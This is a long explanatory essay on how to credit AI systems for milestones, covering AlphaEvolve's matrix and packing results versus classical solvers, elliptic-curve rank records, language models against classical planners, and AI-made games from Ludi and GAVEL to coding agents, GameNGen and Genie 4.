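a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The right side has three multiplications instead of two. But a₁a₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and b₁b₂ only on a column of the second, so a program can calculate each once and use it four times. The rows take 8 multiplications, the columns take 8, and the remaining products take 32, for a total of 48. Waksman's improvement works for any kind of number that allows division by 2.

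Expanding the brackets produces b₂a₂, but the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but generally not for matrices. To multiply very large matrices, a program can divide each one into a 4×4 arrangement of blocks, which are themselves matrices. Strassen's and AlphaEvolve's methods never swap the order of multiplication, so they work on blocks, on blocks within blocks, and so on. The methods of Winograd and Waksman work only at the lowest level, where the entries are plain numbers.

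One fewer multiplication matters because the method is applied recursively. Each time the matrices become four times as wide, AlphaEvolve's method needs 48 times as many multiplications, compared with 49 times for Strassen's. For matrices of width N, the total therefore grows as N^2.7925 instead of N^2.8074.

The number of multiplications needed may also depend on the kind of number used. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a recursive method for multiplying 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method with 48 used the imaginary number √−1. According to Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor*, another method with 48 now needs only fractions, and whether 47 is enough for complex numbers remains an unsolved problem.

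If the milestone is to multiply two 4×4 matrices of ordinary numbers with fewer than 49 multiplications, people reached it in 1968, but AlphaEvolve was first if the method must also work recursively on complex numbers. According to the Maple post, the DeepMind paper gave the wrong impression by saying that getting below 49 had been an open problem for 56 years. In the version dated 16 May 2025, however, Novikov and colleagues say in a footnote to that sentence that the older methods do not work recursively.

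The practical benefit is small either way. According to the post, AlphaEvolve's method uses 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 in Strassen's. Theorists already had methods whose number of operations grows as N^2.3713, and Maple mostly uses the ordinary method because it makes better use of the computer's memory.

Neither side of the argument over matrix multiplication involves a solver. Berthold and colleagues did not attempt the problem. AlphaEvolve began with a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce an error, and rewrote that program in 15 steps. The changes included adding random noise and a penalty that pushes the numbers towards whole and half values. The rewritten program then found the new method.

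### An existing tool that few had tried

For the packing and distance problems, the solvers mostly belong to the middle case of timing, in which a suitable tool existed but nobody had applied it. Berthold and Pólik write in INFORMS's *What GenAI Taught Us About the Future of Global Optimization* (2026) that they tested Xpress because of AlphaEvolve and that the result somewhat surprised them. In their paper with colleagues, they acknowledge that language models helped draw attention to these problems. AlphaEvolve was therefore first, but its records do not show that the problems had been too hard for other software.

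Two details complicate this. FICO released its global solver only in 2022 and has since made it 4.5 times faster, so its present form was still fairly new. Charles Audet and colleagues had also already applied optimisation to the distance problem in 2010, writing it as a nonlinear model and finding new records for up to 30 points. Their record for 29 points stood until Berthold and colleagues improved it.

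Someone has to write a model before a solver can be used, but AlphaEvolve also needs someone to write its scoring program. Georgiev and colleagues report that preparing a problem for AlphaEvolve took up to a few hours on average, and they expect a traditional approach to take considerably longer. That seems doubtful for circles in a square, where the model fits on a few lines and FICO's team changed only five lines of code to replace the square with a rectangle. It is more plausible for circles in an ellipse, because the solver needed a new piece of mathematics, while a scoring program only has to check whether each circle lies inside.

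AlphaEvolve's range is a better defence. Georgiev and colleagues, including Terence Tao, tested it on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They concede that experts could probably have matched some of the individual improvements by traditional methods, but argue that AlphaEvolve can work through large classes of problems without close supervision of each one. It did not always succeed, and sometimes did poorly when the score did not rise smoothly as the answer improved. Outside mathematics, a scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

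Xpress and SCIP are also general tools and accept any problem that can be written in suitable formulas, but some of AlphaEvolve's results do not have that form. In one mode, AlphaEvolve writes a program that must work for every size of a problem. This produced a general construction for the finite field Kakeya problem, a question in finite geometry. Another Google system, Deep Think, proved the construction correct, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. A solver that finds the best coordinates for 11 hexagons does not give a comparable rule for every number of hexagons. The solvers have matched AlphaEvolve on packing and distance problems, but the published comparisons do not show that they can match its other results.

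### Elliptic curves of high rank

A contest in 2026 shows how hard it can be to divide the credit when an AI system uses a technique that people invented. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form

y² = x³ + Ax + B

where A and B are whole numbers or fractions. Quanta Magazine (2024) explains that mathematicians are particularly interested in its rational solutions, those in which x and y are also whole numbers or fractions. A straight line through two such solutions usually meets the curve at a third, so a few solutions can generate many more. The curve's *rank* is roughly the number of independent solutions needed to generate all the others. To show that a curve has rank at least 30, it is enough to list 30 solutions that are independent of each other, which an ordinary program can check.

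Before 2026 the record rank for an elliptic curve was 29, set in 2024. According to Spektrum's *Zahlentheorie*, that increase of one had taken people 18 years. On 20 August 2026 a curve of rank at least 30 appeared on the public Elliptic Curve Rank Leaderboard as *curve #273*. Three days later Ava Howell submitted one of rank at least 31, which Andrej Dujella's *Rank ≥ 31* credits to her and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's Claude beat the old record in days. By 17 October the mathematicians Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had found a curve of rank at least 32, and theHigherGeometer (2026) wrote on Mastodon that they "have the record again".

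Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, covered the race in November under a headline about AI's current limits. The AI-assisted searches used a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006. It starts with a surface that divides into infinitely many elliptic curves, all of fairly high rank, and searches these curves for one with even more independent solutions.

Specialists had used Elkies's 2006 technique for twenty years, whereas people had neglected the packing solvers. Nobody had found the new curves before, so they meet the added-value reading, but part of the credit belongs to Elkies. To measure Claude's share, someone would have to run the 2006 technique for the same computing time with a search program written without AI. The October record can't serve as that test, because AI assisted that search too.

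## Can language models plan better than planning programs?

Hardly anyone had tried a solver on AlphaEvolve's packing problems, but specialists have entered their planning programs in the International Planning Competition since 1998. A *planner* is a solver that looks for a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Because of this long history of competition, the winners are a strong baseline for a language model. Until 2024, language models lost to planners even on tiny problems. In a 2026 comparison, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than any of three leading planners.

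### How a planner delivers a box

Suppose a box is in a warehouse, a truck is at a depot in the same city, and a plane is at that city's airport. The goal is to get the box to another city's airport. A *state* is one arrangement of the box, the truck and the plane. An *action* changes the state. It has *preconditions*, which must hold beforehand, and *effects*, which hold afterwards. For example, loading the box into the truck has the precondition that both are in the same place, and the effect that the box is in the truck and no longer in the warehouse.

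A person usually writes all this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file defines the *domain*, such as deliveries, by listing the possible kinds of action. A second file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal of a particular task.

The shortest plan has seven actions: drive to the warehouse, load the box, drive to the airport, unload it, load it onto the plane, fly, and unload it. A program could find this plan by checking every state, because there are only 36 (three places for the truck, two for the plane and six for the box, including inside each vehicle). With ten boxes there are more than 360 million. Planners therefore use a heuristic, a calculation that estimates how far a state is from the goal. A greedy search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate.

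LAMA, a planner that won a main track of the 2008 competition, combines two heuristics. The first estimates how far away the goal is by counting the *landmarks* that remain. *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014) defines landmarks as conditions that must become true at some point in every plan. In the example, the landmarks include the box being in the truck, at the first airport and in the plane.

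The other, a variant of the FF heuristic, solves an easier version of the task in which no action ever makes anything false, and uses the length of that solution as its estimate. Suppose the truck must also end up back at the depot. The real plan then has eight actions, but the estimate is still seven, because in the easier version the truck never stops being at the depot. Once LAMA has a plan, it keeps searching for better ones until time runs out.

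### Five blocks on a table

In 2022 Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University developed PlanBench, a set of planning tests for language models. The group has tested many models on one part of it, 600 tasks from Blocksworld, where a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks one block at a time. Each task has only three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reported that the best ordinary language model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the tasks. Fast Downward, the planner that LAMA builds on, solved all 600 on a personal computer, in about a quarter of a second each.

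The group also disguised the tasks by renaming the actions and objects, which makes no difference to a planner. No ordinary model then solved even 5% of them. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) took such failures as a sign that models retrieve plans resembling ones they have seen rather than planning. They also argued that a system that spends the same time on every word, however hard the question, cannot be reasoning in a principled way. But they thought models could usefully propose plans for more reliable programs to check.

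The renaming test was good evidence about the models of the time, but the conclusion did not hold for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, so it can use more computation on harder questions. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary tasks, 52.8% of the disguised ones, and 37.3% when the names were random strings. It was still unreliable, solving 23.6% of 110 larger tasks with 6 to 20 blocks and recognising only 27% of the impossible goals that Valmeekam and colleagues gave it. They classed o1 as a new kind of model, a "large reasoning model", so they could accept its results without withdrawing what they had said about the older kind.

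### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which they updated in 2026. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 competition, so that the models could not have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks.

Each model received the PDDL files, examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt at each task and no tools, and a separate program checked whether its plan worked. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Two of them, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had won tracks of the 2023 competition.

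| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (a lift carrying passengers) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
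| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| All 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 231 |

Gemini solved more tasks than each of the three planners in Blocksworld, Childsnack, Floortile and Spanner, and fewer than any of them in Miconic, Rovers, Sokoban and Transport. It fell furthest behind in Rovers, where LAMA solved more than twice as many tasks. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

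Spanner also exposes a weakness in a common heuristic. A worker walks down a one-way corridor to a gate with loose nuts, and each spanner works only once, so the worker has to pick up enough of them on the way. LAMA solved only 15 of these tasks, probably because its FF heuristic ignores that tightening a nut uses up a spanner. One spanner then seems enough for all the nuts, and walking past the others seems harmless.

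When the researchers replaced all the names with random strings, Gemini's total fell by 14 tasks and GPT-5's by 53, to 152. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it still often recognised four of the domains, for instance identifying Sokoban from the rules about pushing things around a grid. But recognition can't account for much of its score on the scrambled tasks, because it lost seven tasks in total across those four domains and the same number across the four it never recognised.

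Language models have improved quickly at planning. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks with ordinary names, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205. Developers have released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these scores are a lower limit on what models can do now.

Smaller models may still be weak at specific parts of planning. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 1,040 questions about planning. Among these, larger models and models that reasoned at length were better at identifying which actions were possible and what effects those actions would have. They were hardly better at identifying which facts could ever become true, or which facts must be true at some point in every plan. LAMA computes the latter, called landmarks, before it starts searching.

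### Did the planners really lose?

Gemini beat each planner separately, but running all three planners on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini. That figure is the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. Running all three would still take very little computing power, and the planners would win easily if Gemini were limited to the same amount. Each planner used a single processor core and typically finished within seconds when it succeeded. Google doesn't publish Gemini's hardware needs, but DeepSeek-R1, an open model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that models use orders of magnitude more energy than planners.

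The test also accepted any plan that worked, however long. A delivery company would care about length, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage at finding the shortest plan.

The planners in this comparison are general programs that get all their information about blocks or spanners from the PDDL files. A program written for one domain can do much better. In Blocksworld, it can put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up. This always works and moves each block at most twice, so even 477 blocks take at most 954 moves, which a computer could list in well under a second. Such a program would solve all 45 Blocksworld tasks, compared with Gemini's 34 and Scorpion Maidu's 29. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often used this strategy, so its failures probably came from losing track of a long plan. A short program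 would also solve every Spanner task by picking up spanners in the order it reaches them until it has one for each nut. Nobody knows a simple strategy like this for Sokoban.

On the outcome reading, machines had reached this milestone long before language models did. Gemini clearly reached it on the method reading, since it had no tools, and "language models can't plan" is no longer a defensible summary. It also meets the generality reading, because the same model writes essays and computer programs. Whether it meets the added-value reading is harder to judge. Gemini solved at least 13 Childsnack tasks that DecStar, the best planner there, did not, but anyone who wants those plans and already has the PDDL files could probably write a program to solve Childsnack for less money. Jendrik Seipp, one of the three researchers, similarly called using a model as the planner "rarely the best choice"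 in the abstract of his talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

### Asking in ordinary language

Most people with a delivery to plan don't have PDDL files and couldn't write them. They can give a language model the request in the words they would use with a colleague. When a planner can already do the task, this is the main thing the model adds. The model doesn't have to do the planning itself, because it can translate the request into PDDL and leave the search to a planner.

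*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combined GPT-4 with Fast Downward in an early hybrid of this kind. The hybrid solved 90% of 20 Blocksworld tasks, while GPT-4 alone found a working plan for 30% and a shortest plan for 15%. However, an expert had to write the domain file in advance, so GPT-4 translated only the objects, starting state and goal. GPT-4 also needed a sample translation, and without one the hybrid solved no tasks in any of seven domains.

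By 2026 models could write the domain file too. In *PDDLCoder*, Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026) gave a model a plain description of a task and the names of the available actions, but not their preconditions or effects. The model wrote both PDDL files and could then use several tools. One checked the files' syntax, and another, Fast Downward, searched for a plan for up to a minute. If it found one, a separate call to the model compared the plan with the original description and reported anything that looked impossible. The model could then edit the files and try again.

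The researchers ran the resulting plans in simulators built from the correct rules. The hybrid solved 95 of 106 tasks (89.6%) with the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash. The same model solved 79 (74.5%) when it planned directly, and an earlier translation system solved 48 (45.3%).

More surprisingly, removing the step that compares the plan with the description left the hybrid solving only 73 tasks, fewer than the model solved by planning directly. In one of the four domains, which involves moving coloured rings between pegs, the hybrid's success rate fell from 93% to 40%. The model often left out the rule that the arm can't take a ring from underneath another, so the planner produced correct plans for the wrong problem.

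Language models often seem to get actions wrong when they translate task descriptions into PDDL, the input language for planners. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three translation methods across nine models. After up to three rounds of correction, about 90% of the domain files were valid PDDL, but their actions often differed from the reference versions. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, the three methods averaged 57 to 64 for preconditions and 61 to 70 for effects. The researchers suggest that descriptions usually state what an action does but leave the reader to infer its preconditions. A planner guarantees only that its plan is correct for the files it receives.

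The hybrid solved 16 more tasks than direct planning, but it produced more than four times as much text per task and read about 70 times as much. Laule and colleagues ran each version only once. Still, direct planning failed on every task with more than 100 objects, and the hybrid solved the largest task in the test.

On the outcome reading, the hybrid as a whole gets the credit, because the milestone is a working plan from a written request. On the method reading, the model gets credit for the translation, but Fast Downward found the plan by classical search. The generality reading favours the model more, since it can read a request about almost anything, although the planner also accepts any domain that fits PDDL. On the added-value reading, the model's credit depends on the user, because it mostly saves time for PDDL experts but makes planners usable for everyone else.

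### Letting the model write the heuristic

The other hybrid uses the model only before planning starts. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write a heuristic for each of eight domains as a short Python program. The prompt included the domain file, two sample tasks, and heuristics for two other domains. They requested 25 candidates per domain, tested each on training tasks, and kept the one that solved the most. A simple planner called Pyperplan then used it in a greedy search on 90 new and generally much larger tasks per domain.

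DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for Blocksworld looks at every block that is in the wrong place and adds

1 + 2 × (number of blocks on top of it)

to the estimate. A misplaced block under two others therefore adds 5. The estimate can be too high, but a bad heuristic only makes the search slower. It can't produce an invalid plan, because the planner itself applies the rules for every action.

| Heuristic | Planner | Solved out of 720 |
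|---|---|---|
| None | Pyperplan | 120 |
| FF | Pyperplan | 243 |
| Best traditional heuristic | Fast Downward | 324 |
| Learned separately for each domain | Fast Downward | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek-R1 | Pyperplan | 373 |

Only the heuristic changed in the comparison within Pyperplan, so it is a clean replacement test. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 253 more tasks than a search with no heuristic, but only 130 more than FF, so 130 better measures the model's contribution. Most of the 130 came from Blocksworld and Spanner, two domains with simple solutions. In Floortile, FF solved 10 tasks and the model's heuristic solved 4. The result against Fast Downward is impressive because that planner runs in C++, which is much faster than Python. But all the rows use plain greedy search with a single heuristic, while full planners such as LAMA combine several techniques.

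Newer models have raised the score in some cases, but models that are stronger in general don't necessarily write better heuristics. On the researchers' online leaderboard, GPT-5 is listed as solving 450 of the 720 tasks. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) tested heuristics written by language models in a form of planning that breaks large tasks into smaller ones. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each solved 148 of 180 tasks, but Gemini 3 Pro solved only 100, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 wrote usable heuristics for just one of six domains.

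Credit is divided differently here than in the translation hybrid. On a strict method reading, the language model gets no credit, because no learned model runs while the planner searches. As with AlphaEvolve's packings, a classical program does the task and a language model wrote part of that program. On the generality reading, DeepSeek-R1 deserves credit for writing heuristics for all eight domains, though each heuristic works in only one. On the added-value reading, it deserves credit for the improvement over FF. Experts could have written heuristics for these domains by hand, but that takes much skilled work, and the model fees for all the paper's experiments came to about $7.

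In *Planning in the LLM Era*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue that the field should generally use models this way, to build planners that people can test once and then run with little compute. They also discuss a third approach, in which the model writes a complete program for a domain, like the one that puts every block on the table. This approach suits domains with a known strategy, but a domain like Sokoban still needs search.

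## When has an AI created a game?

A simulator can check whether a plan works, but there is no comparable check for whether an AI has created a game. People use the phrase "created a game" for four different tasks. A program can make levels for a game that people designed, invent the rules of a new game, write a game as working code, or generate every frame with a neural network, so that no game code runs. Classical software was making levels by 1980, and by 2009 a company was selling two board games that a program had invented.

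### Levels that nobody drew

Procedural generation means making game content with an algorithm instead of by hand. Rogue, which Michael Toy and Glenn Wichman wrote around 1980, builds a new dungeon every time someone plays. The program divides the screen into nine squares, puts a room of random size in most of them, and joins the rooms with corridors so the player can reach each one. It then scatters monsters and treasure.

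Elite, a space-trading game from 1984, uses procedural generation to save memory. The home computers of the time had little room for a list of 2,048 planets, so the program calculates them. It starts with three fixed numbers, then repeatedly adds all three, drops the first and puts the sum at the end. From 1, 2 and 3 it would get 2, 3 and 6, then 3, 6 and 11. These numbers determine each planet's name, government and economy. Since the starting numbers never change, every player finds the same planets.

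If only the outcome counts, machines have therefore made levels for decades. But hardly anyone would say that Rogue creates games, because Toy and Wichman had already decided how the player moves, fights and wins. *GameDevBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes procedural generation as a replacement for asset creation, which is only one part of making a game.

### How Ludi invented Yavalath

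Before a program can invent rules, it needs a way to write them down. *Rules and mechanics*, a chapter by Nelson, Togelius and colleagues, explains that an ordinary programming language is a poor choice because almost nothing one can write in it is a game, and much of it doesn't run. Cameron Browne, who co-wrote the chapter, gave his program Ludi a small language made of board-game concepts. In that language, the winning condition of tic-tac-toe is `(end (All win (in-a-row 3)))`.

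Ludi then generated new games by evolutionary search, starting from 79 existing games. At each step it picked two games that scored well, swapped parts of their rules and made random changes. It threw out the result if the rules made no sense or were too similar to another game's. Otherwise it played the new game against itself many times.

A game failed if most contests ended in draws, if one side won too often, or if play was too short or too long. Ludi scored the remaining games on subtler qualities, such as drama, which is high when the eventual winner spends several moves in a losing position before recovering. Browne had compared all 57 measures with people's ratings of existing games. None of the measures based only on the rules was useful. Apart from that comparison with ratings, people wrote the whole method, so Ludi is very nearly classical software.

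In one week Ludi produced 1,389 games, of which 19 were playable. The best known is Yavalath, a two-player game on a hexagonal board of 61 cells. Its ending rule is `(end (All win (in-a-row 4)) (All lose (in-a-row 3)))`. Because making three in a row loses, a player gets four by placing two pieces, leaving a gap, placing a third piece beyond it, and then filling the gap. The opponent has to block the gap first, but loses if the blocking piece completes three of their own in a row, so good players try to force such blocks.

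The Spanish publisher Nestorgames released Yavalath in 2009, along with Ndengrod, another game created by Browne's program Ludi, which it renamed Pentalath. Browne reported in *Evolutionary Game Design*, his entry for a 2012 award, that BoardGameGeek users ranked Yavalath 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games. A human designer, Dieter Stein, had worked on a similar idea but never found rules that worked. Browne was arguing for his own program in the entry, but the sales and the ranking depended on other people's judgement.

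Browne told Nathan (2018), in *Brief interview with Dr Cameron Browne*, that the only manual input was his choice of the 79 starting games. That may be true of the run, but he had also written the language and the measures, and Ludi could use only the kinds of rules he had defined. Even so, Ludi found Yavalath without anyone having to think of it first. On the outcome reading, a machine had invented a good game by 2007, and on the added-value reading, it had given players something new.

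### GAVEL and the missing comparison

*GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) puts a language model inside the same kind of search. It uses Ludii, which succeeded Browne's language and describes more than 1,000 games. The program removes one bracketed part of a game's rules, such as the description of the board, and the model, trained on 574 Ludii games, writes a replacement. To preserve variety, the program makes each new game compete only with similar games.

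GAVEL first rejects games that don't run or that leave players with too few choices. A search program then plays each remaining game ten times. Six measures, including balance between the players and how often skilled play beats random play, each give a number from 0 to 1. The program combines them with the harmonic mean:

score = 6 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂ + … + 1/m₆)

One serious flaw greatly lowers a game's overall score. A game that scores 1 on five measures and 0.1 on the sixth gets 6/15, or 0.4, although its ordinary average is 0.85.

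Starting from 14 games, GAVEL filled an average of 107 categories with games scoring above 0.5. The same model without the evolutionary search filled 83, and GPT-4o, given examples and asked for a new game, filled 81. In categories that contained no existing Ludii game, GAVEL averaged 22, the model without the search 11, and GPT-4o 15, but with only three runs each, those differences could be chance.

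These comparisons show that the search helped, but not how much the language model helped, because every version in the study had one. The replacement test would be to swap the model for random rule changes, as Ludi used, and allow the same number of attempts. Random points gave strong results in geometry, so the model might not do much better than random changes here.

Todd and colleagues highlight a GAVEL game called YavaGo, which descends from Yavalath. A player wins with five in a row, loses with four in a row, and captures pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. Ndengrod had already combined five in a row with Go's captures, so Ludi's two published games, Yavalath and Ndengrod, contain nearly everything in YavaGo. GAVEL's clearer advance is range, since its language, Ludii, covers many more kinds of game than Ludi's did. The model also often adds equipment that the rules never use, such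 as dice, and the researchers relied on experts to pick out the interesting games.

### Games written by coding agents

A *coding agent* is a language model that can write files, run programs and read the results. Jin (2026) reports in *Grok 4.6 за 48 часов создал 3D-шутер* that in August 2026 Elon Musk showed a 3D shooter that Grok 4.6, a model from his company, had built in 48 hours. Companies choose which demonstrations to show, so tests on many games give a better idea of what agents usually produce.

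*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 108 tasks based on popular commercial games, each cut down to one part, such as a single boss fight or race. For each task, the agent got an empty folder, reference pictures and a description of 2,500 to 5,100 words. The description contained the complete game design, so the agent did not have to invent any rules. A typical build took about three to eight hours, depending on the model.

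The researchers judged the games in three ways. Test programs checked whether the code followed the design, another AI model rated recordings of play, and people played two games built for the same task and voted without knowing which model had made each. The table's last column shows the expected percentage of votes for a model against an average opponent among the other three.

| Model | Code tests (of 100) | 3D presentation (of 100) | Playability (of 100) | Human preference |
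|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 57.8 | 68.4 | 69.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.4 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 64.9 | 25.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 23.5 | 54.9 | 35.8 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 did equally well on the code tests, but people liked Astra's games far more. Bai and colleagues attribute this preference to how the agents checked their work. Kimi K3 spent most of its debugging on tests that never display the game, while the two OpenAI models mostly built the whole game and ran it. The votes don't show whether any of the games were fun, because the comparison included no human-made games and a vote of "both bad" counted the same as a tie.

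Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Code to Playable Systems*, asked the more basic question of whether a player can finish the game. They gave agents artwork, a detailed design and an hour to build each of 50 games on one of five existing *game engines*, software that supplies what most games need, such as graphics, collisions and keyboard input. A hidden program then played each game by pressing its controls.

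Nearly all the games started properly, but the test program could reach the ending in only 16% of runs. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65.0 of 90 points, compared with 41.0 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Engineers who directed coding agents averaged 87.3, after 6 to 14 hours of work on each game. About nine in ten of the unsupervised runs ended before the time limit, usually when the agent judged its game finished, so the limit doesn't explain the gap. No agent spent more than 13.3% of its steps playing or looking at the game.

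Other tests found the same unevenness. In *GameCraft-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 54% for core mechanics but 39% for depth of content. In *SWE-Game* (2026), the best score for building a game from a short brief was 50.38 out of 100. *SWE-Game* also compared its judges with human labels. Programs that operated the game had a balanced accuracy of 93%, compared with 78% for a model watching video.

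### How much the engine contributes

Dong and colleagues had agents rebuild some of the games on a different engine. In five of six pairings, the same games scored higher on Unity or Unreal Engine than on a simpler engine, by as much as 21.5 points. This is probably because Unity and Unreal check more of the project before the game runs, so the agent gets error messages it can act on. Kimi K3's agent, which never played or looked at its games, scored 55.7 on the Unity tasks and 5.8 on the Defold tasks. That gap is consistent with this explanation, although the two sets of tasks involved different games.

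Agents in the browser test depended less on ready-made software. They could choose their own tools, though Bai and colleagues supplied instructions for Three.js, a library that draws 3D graphics. The agents avoided most of the artistic work. GPT-6 Astra's games contained an average of 17 simple built-in shapes and fewer than one downloaded model, and only a few used an AI-generated 3D model.

Neither study had agents write their own graphics and collision code to see how far scores would fall, so the engine's full contribution is unknown. That contribution matters less on the outcome reading, because human studios use the same engines. On a strict method reading, the agent made the game but no learned model runs it, as with the packing programs that AlphaEvolve wrote. The added value is greatest for people who can't program. For a professional, the relevant comparison is with how long the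 same game takes without an agent, which Dong and colleagues did not measure.

### DOOM without its program

In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) replaced the game code with a neural network. An ordinary game repeatedly updates its state according to the player's input, then draws the result. Their system, GameNGen, has no separate record of the player's health or position. The network generates each new frame from the last 64 frames and the last 64 actions.

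The researchers first trained a program to play the 1993 shooter DOOM and recorded its games, including its clumsy early ones. They then retrained Stable Diffusion, a network that makes pictures from text, on 70 million examples from these recordings. The network works from its own earlier frames, so small errors would normally build up and ruin the picture within a few seconds. To prevent this, the researchers added random noise to the earlier frames during training, so the network learned to correct faulty pictures.

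The network refines each frame in four passes of 10 milliseconds each, then takes another 10 milliseconds to turn the result into pixels. At 50 milliseconds a frame, it produces 20 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips.

Ten people watched short clips of GameNGen beside clips of the real game and tried to pick the real one. They were right 58% of the time with 1.6-second clips and 60% with 3.2-second clips, compared with 50% for guessing. With three-second clips taken after five to ten minutes of play, they were right 50% of the time. Playing is a harder test for the system than watching. The researchers, who knew its weaknesses, could often identify the real game after a few seconds of play.

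The main weakness is memory, since 64 frames cover only 3.2 seconds. Ammunition and health counts last longer because they stay on the screen. The network has to predict other details from what was typical in the recordings. For example, an enemy may appear if a player keeps firing at nothing, because shooting in the recordings usually meant that an enemy was there. Simply adding more frames to the memory hardly helped.

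An obvious objection is that DOOM already runs better as ordinary software. Valevski and colleagues mention that people have run it on kitchen appliances. GameNGen needs an AI chip to produce a less reliable copy, and it could not have learned the game without recordings of the original program. It gave players nothing they didn't already have, so it would not count on the added-value reading.

The researchers reply that DOOM was a test of whether a network could run a complex game at all, as a step toward games that people create from descriptions or example pictures. This is a good reason to do the experiment, but it concerns what later systems might do. The paper lists among GameNGen's limitations that it can't easily make new games.

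### Genie's worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models come closer to that aim. The first, from early 2024, learned from video without any record of which buttons people had pressed (gen-ai.news, *Genie 4*, 2026). Genie 3, announced in August 2025, turned a written description into a world that users could explore at 24 frames a second, and kept it consistent for a few minutes.

Genie 4 followed on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes worlds that users can make from text and images, then explore and change in real time. The new model adds sound and talking characters. *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reports that Gemini models work in the background to keep the world consistent, but that longer sessions still show visual faults. Google opened Genie 4 to AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*,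 2026).

The objection about DOOM doesn't apply to Genie, because no existing program contains the castle that a user has just described. Procedural generation is a better baseline, since it also makes places that nobody designed individually. But a procedurally generated game like Elite can only make planets of the kinds its programmers provided for, while Genie accepts almost any description.

A coding agent with a game engine is a harder baseline to beat. It also starts from a description, and although it may need hours, the finished program stores where everything is. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the contrasting example of a player who turns a corner in a castle and comes back to find an extra tower. A filmmaker might not mind, but a game usually has to keep track of such things. In Yavalath, losing track of one piece can change who wins.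 Genie 4 has clearly made explorable worlds that nobody programmed, which is an achievement on the added-value reading, but these worlds do not yet have the goals and dependable rules of a game.

### What Musk promised

In September 2026, Musk said Grok would be able to make "photo-realistic and physics-precise games" after the release of a new coding model (Allan, 2026, *Forget GTA 6 (ahem)*). Of the four tasks, writing a program fits this claim best. Generating new levels would not be enough, and neither would inventing a set of rules like Yavalath's, which has no graphics or physics. A model that generates frames might achieve photorealism, but the "physics-precise" standard would be hard to meet in a world where towers can appear.

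A coding agent could meet the promise by using Unreal Engine, and much of the realism and physics would then come from software that people had already written. Musk did not say the game had to be original or enjoyable, so a close copy of an existing game would also meet the promise. Allan's example of what Grok 4.7 could already do was a "GTA-style game" made from one prompt.

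## Does a result count if the model used tools or a scaffold?

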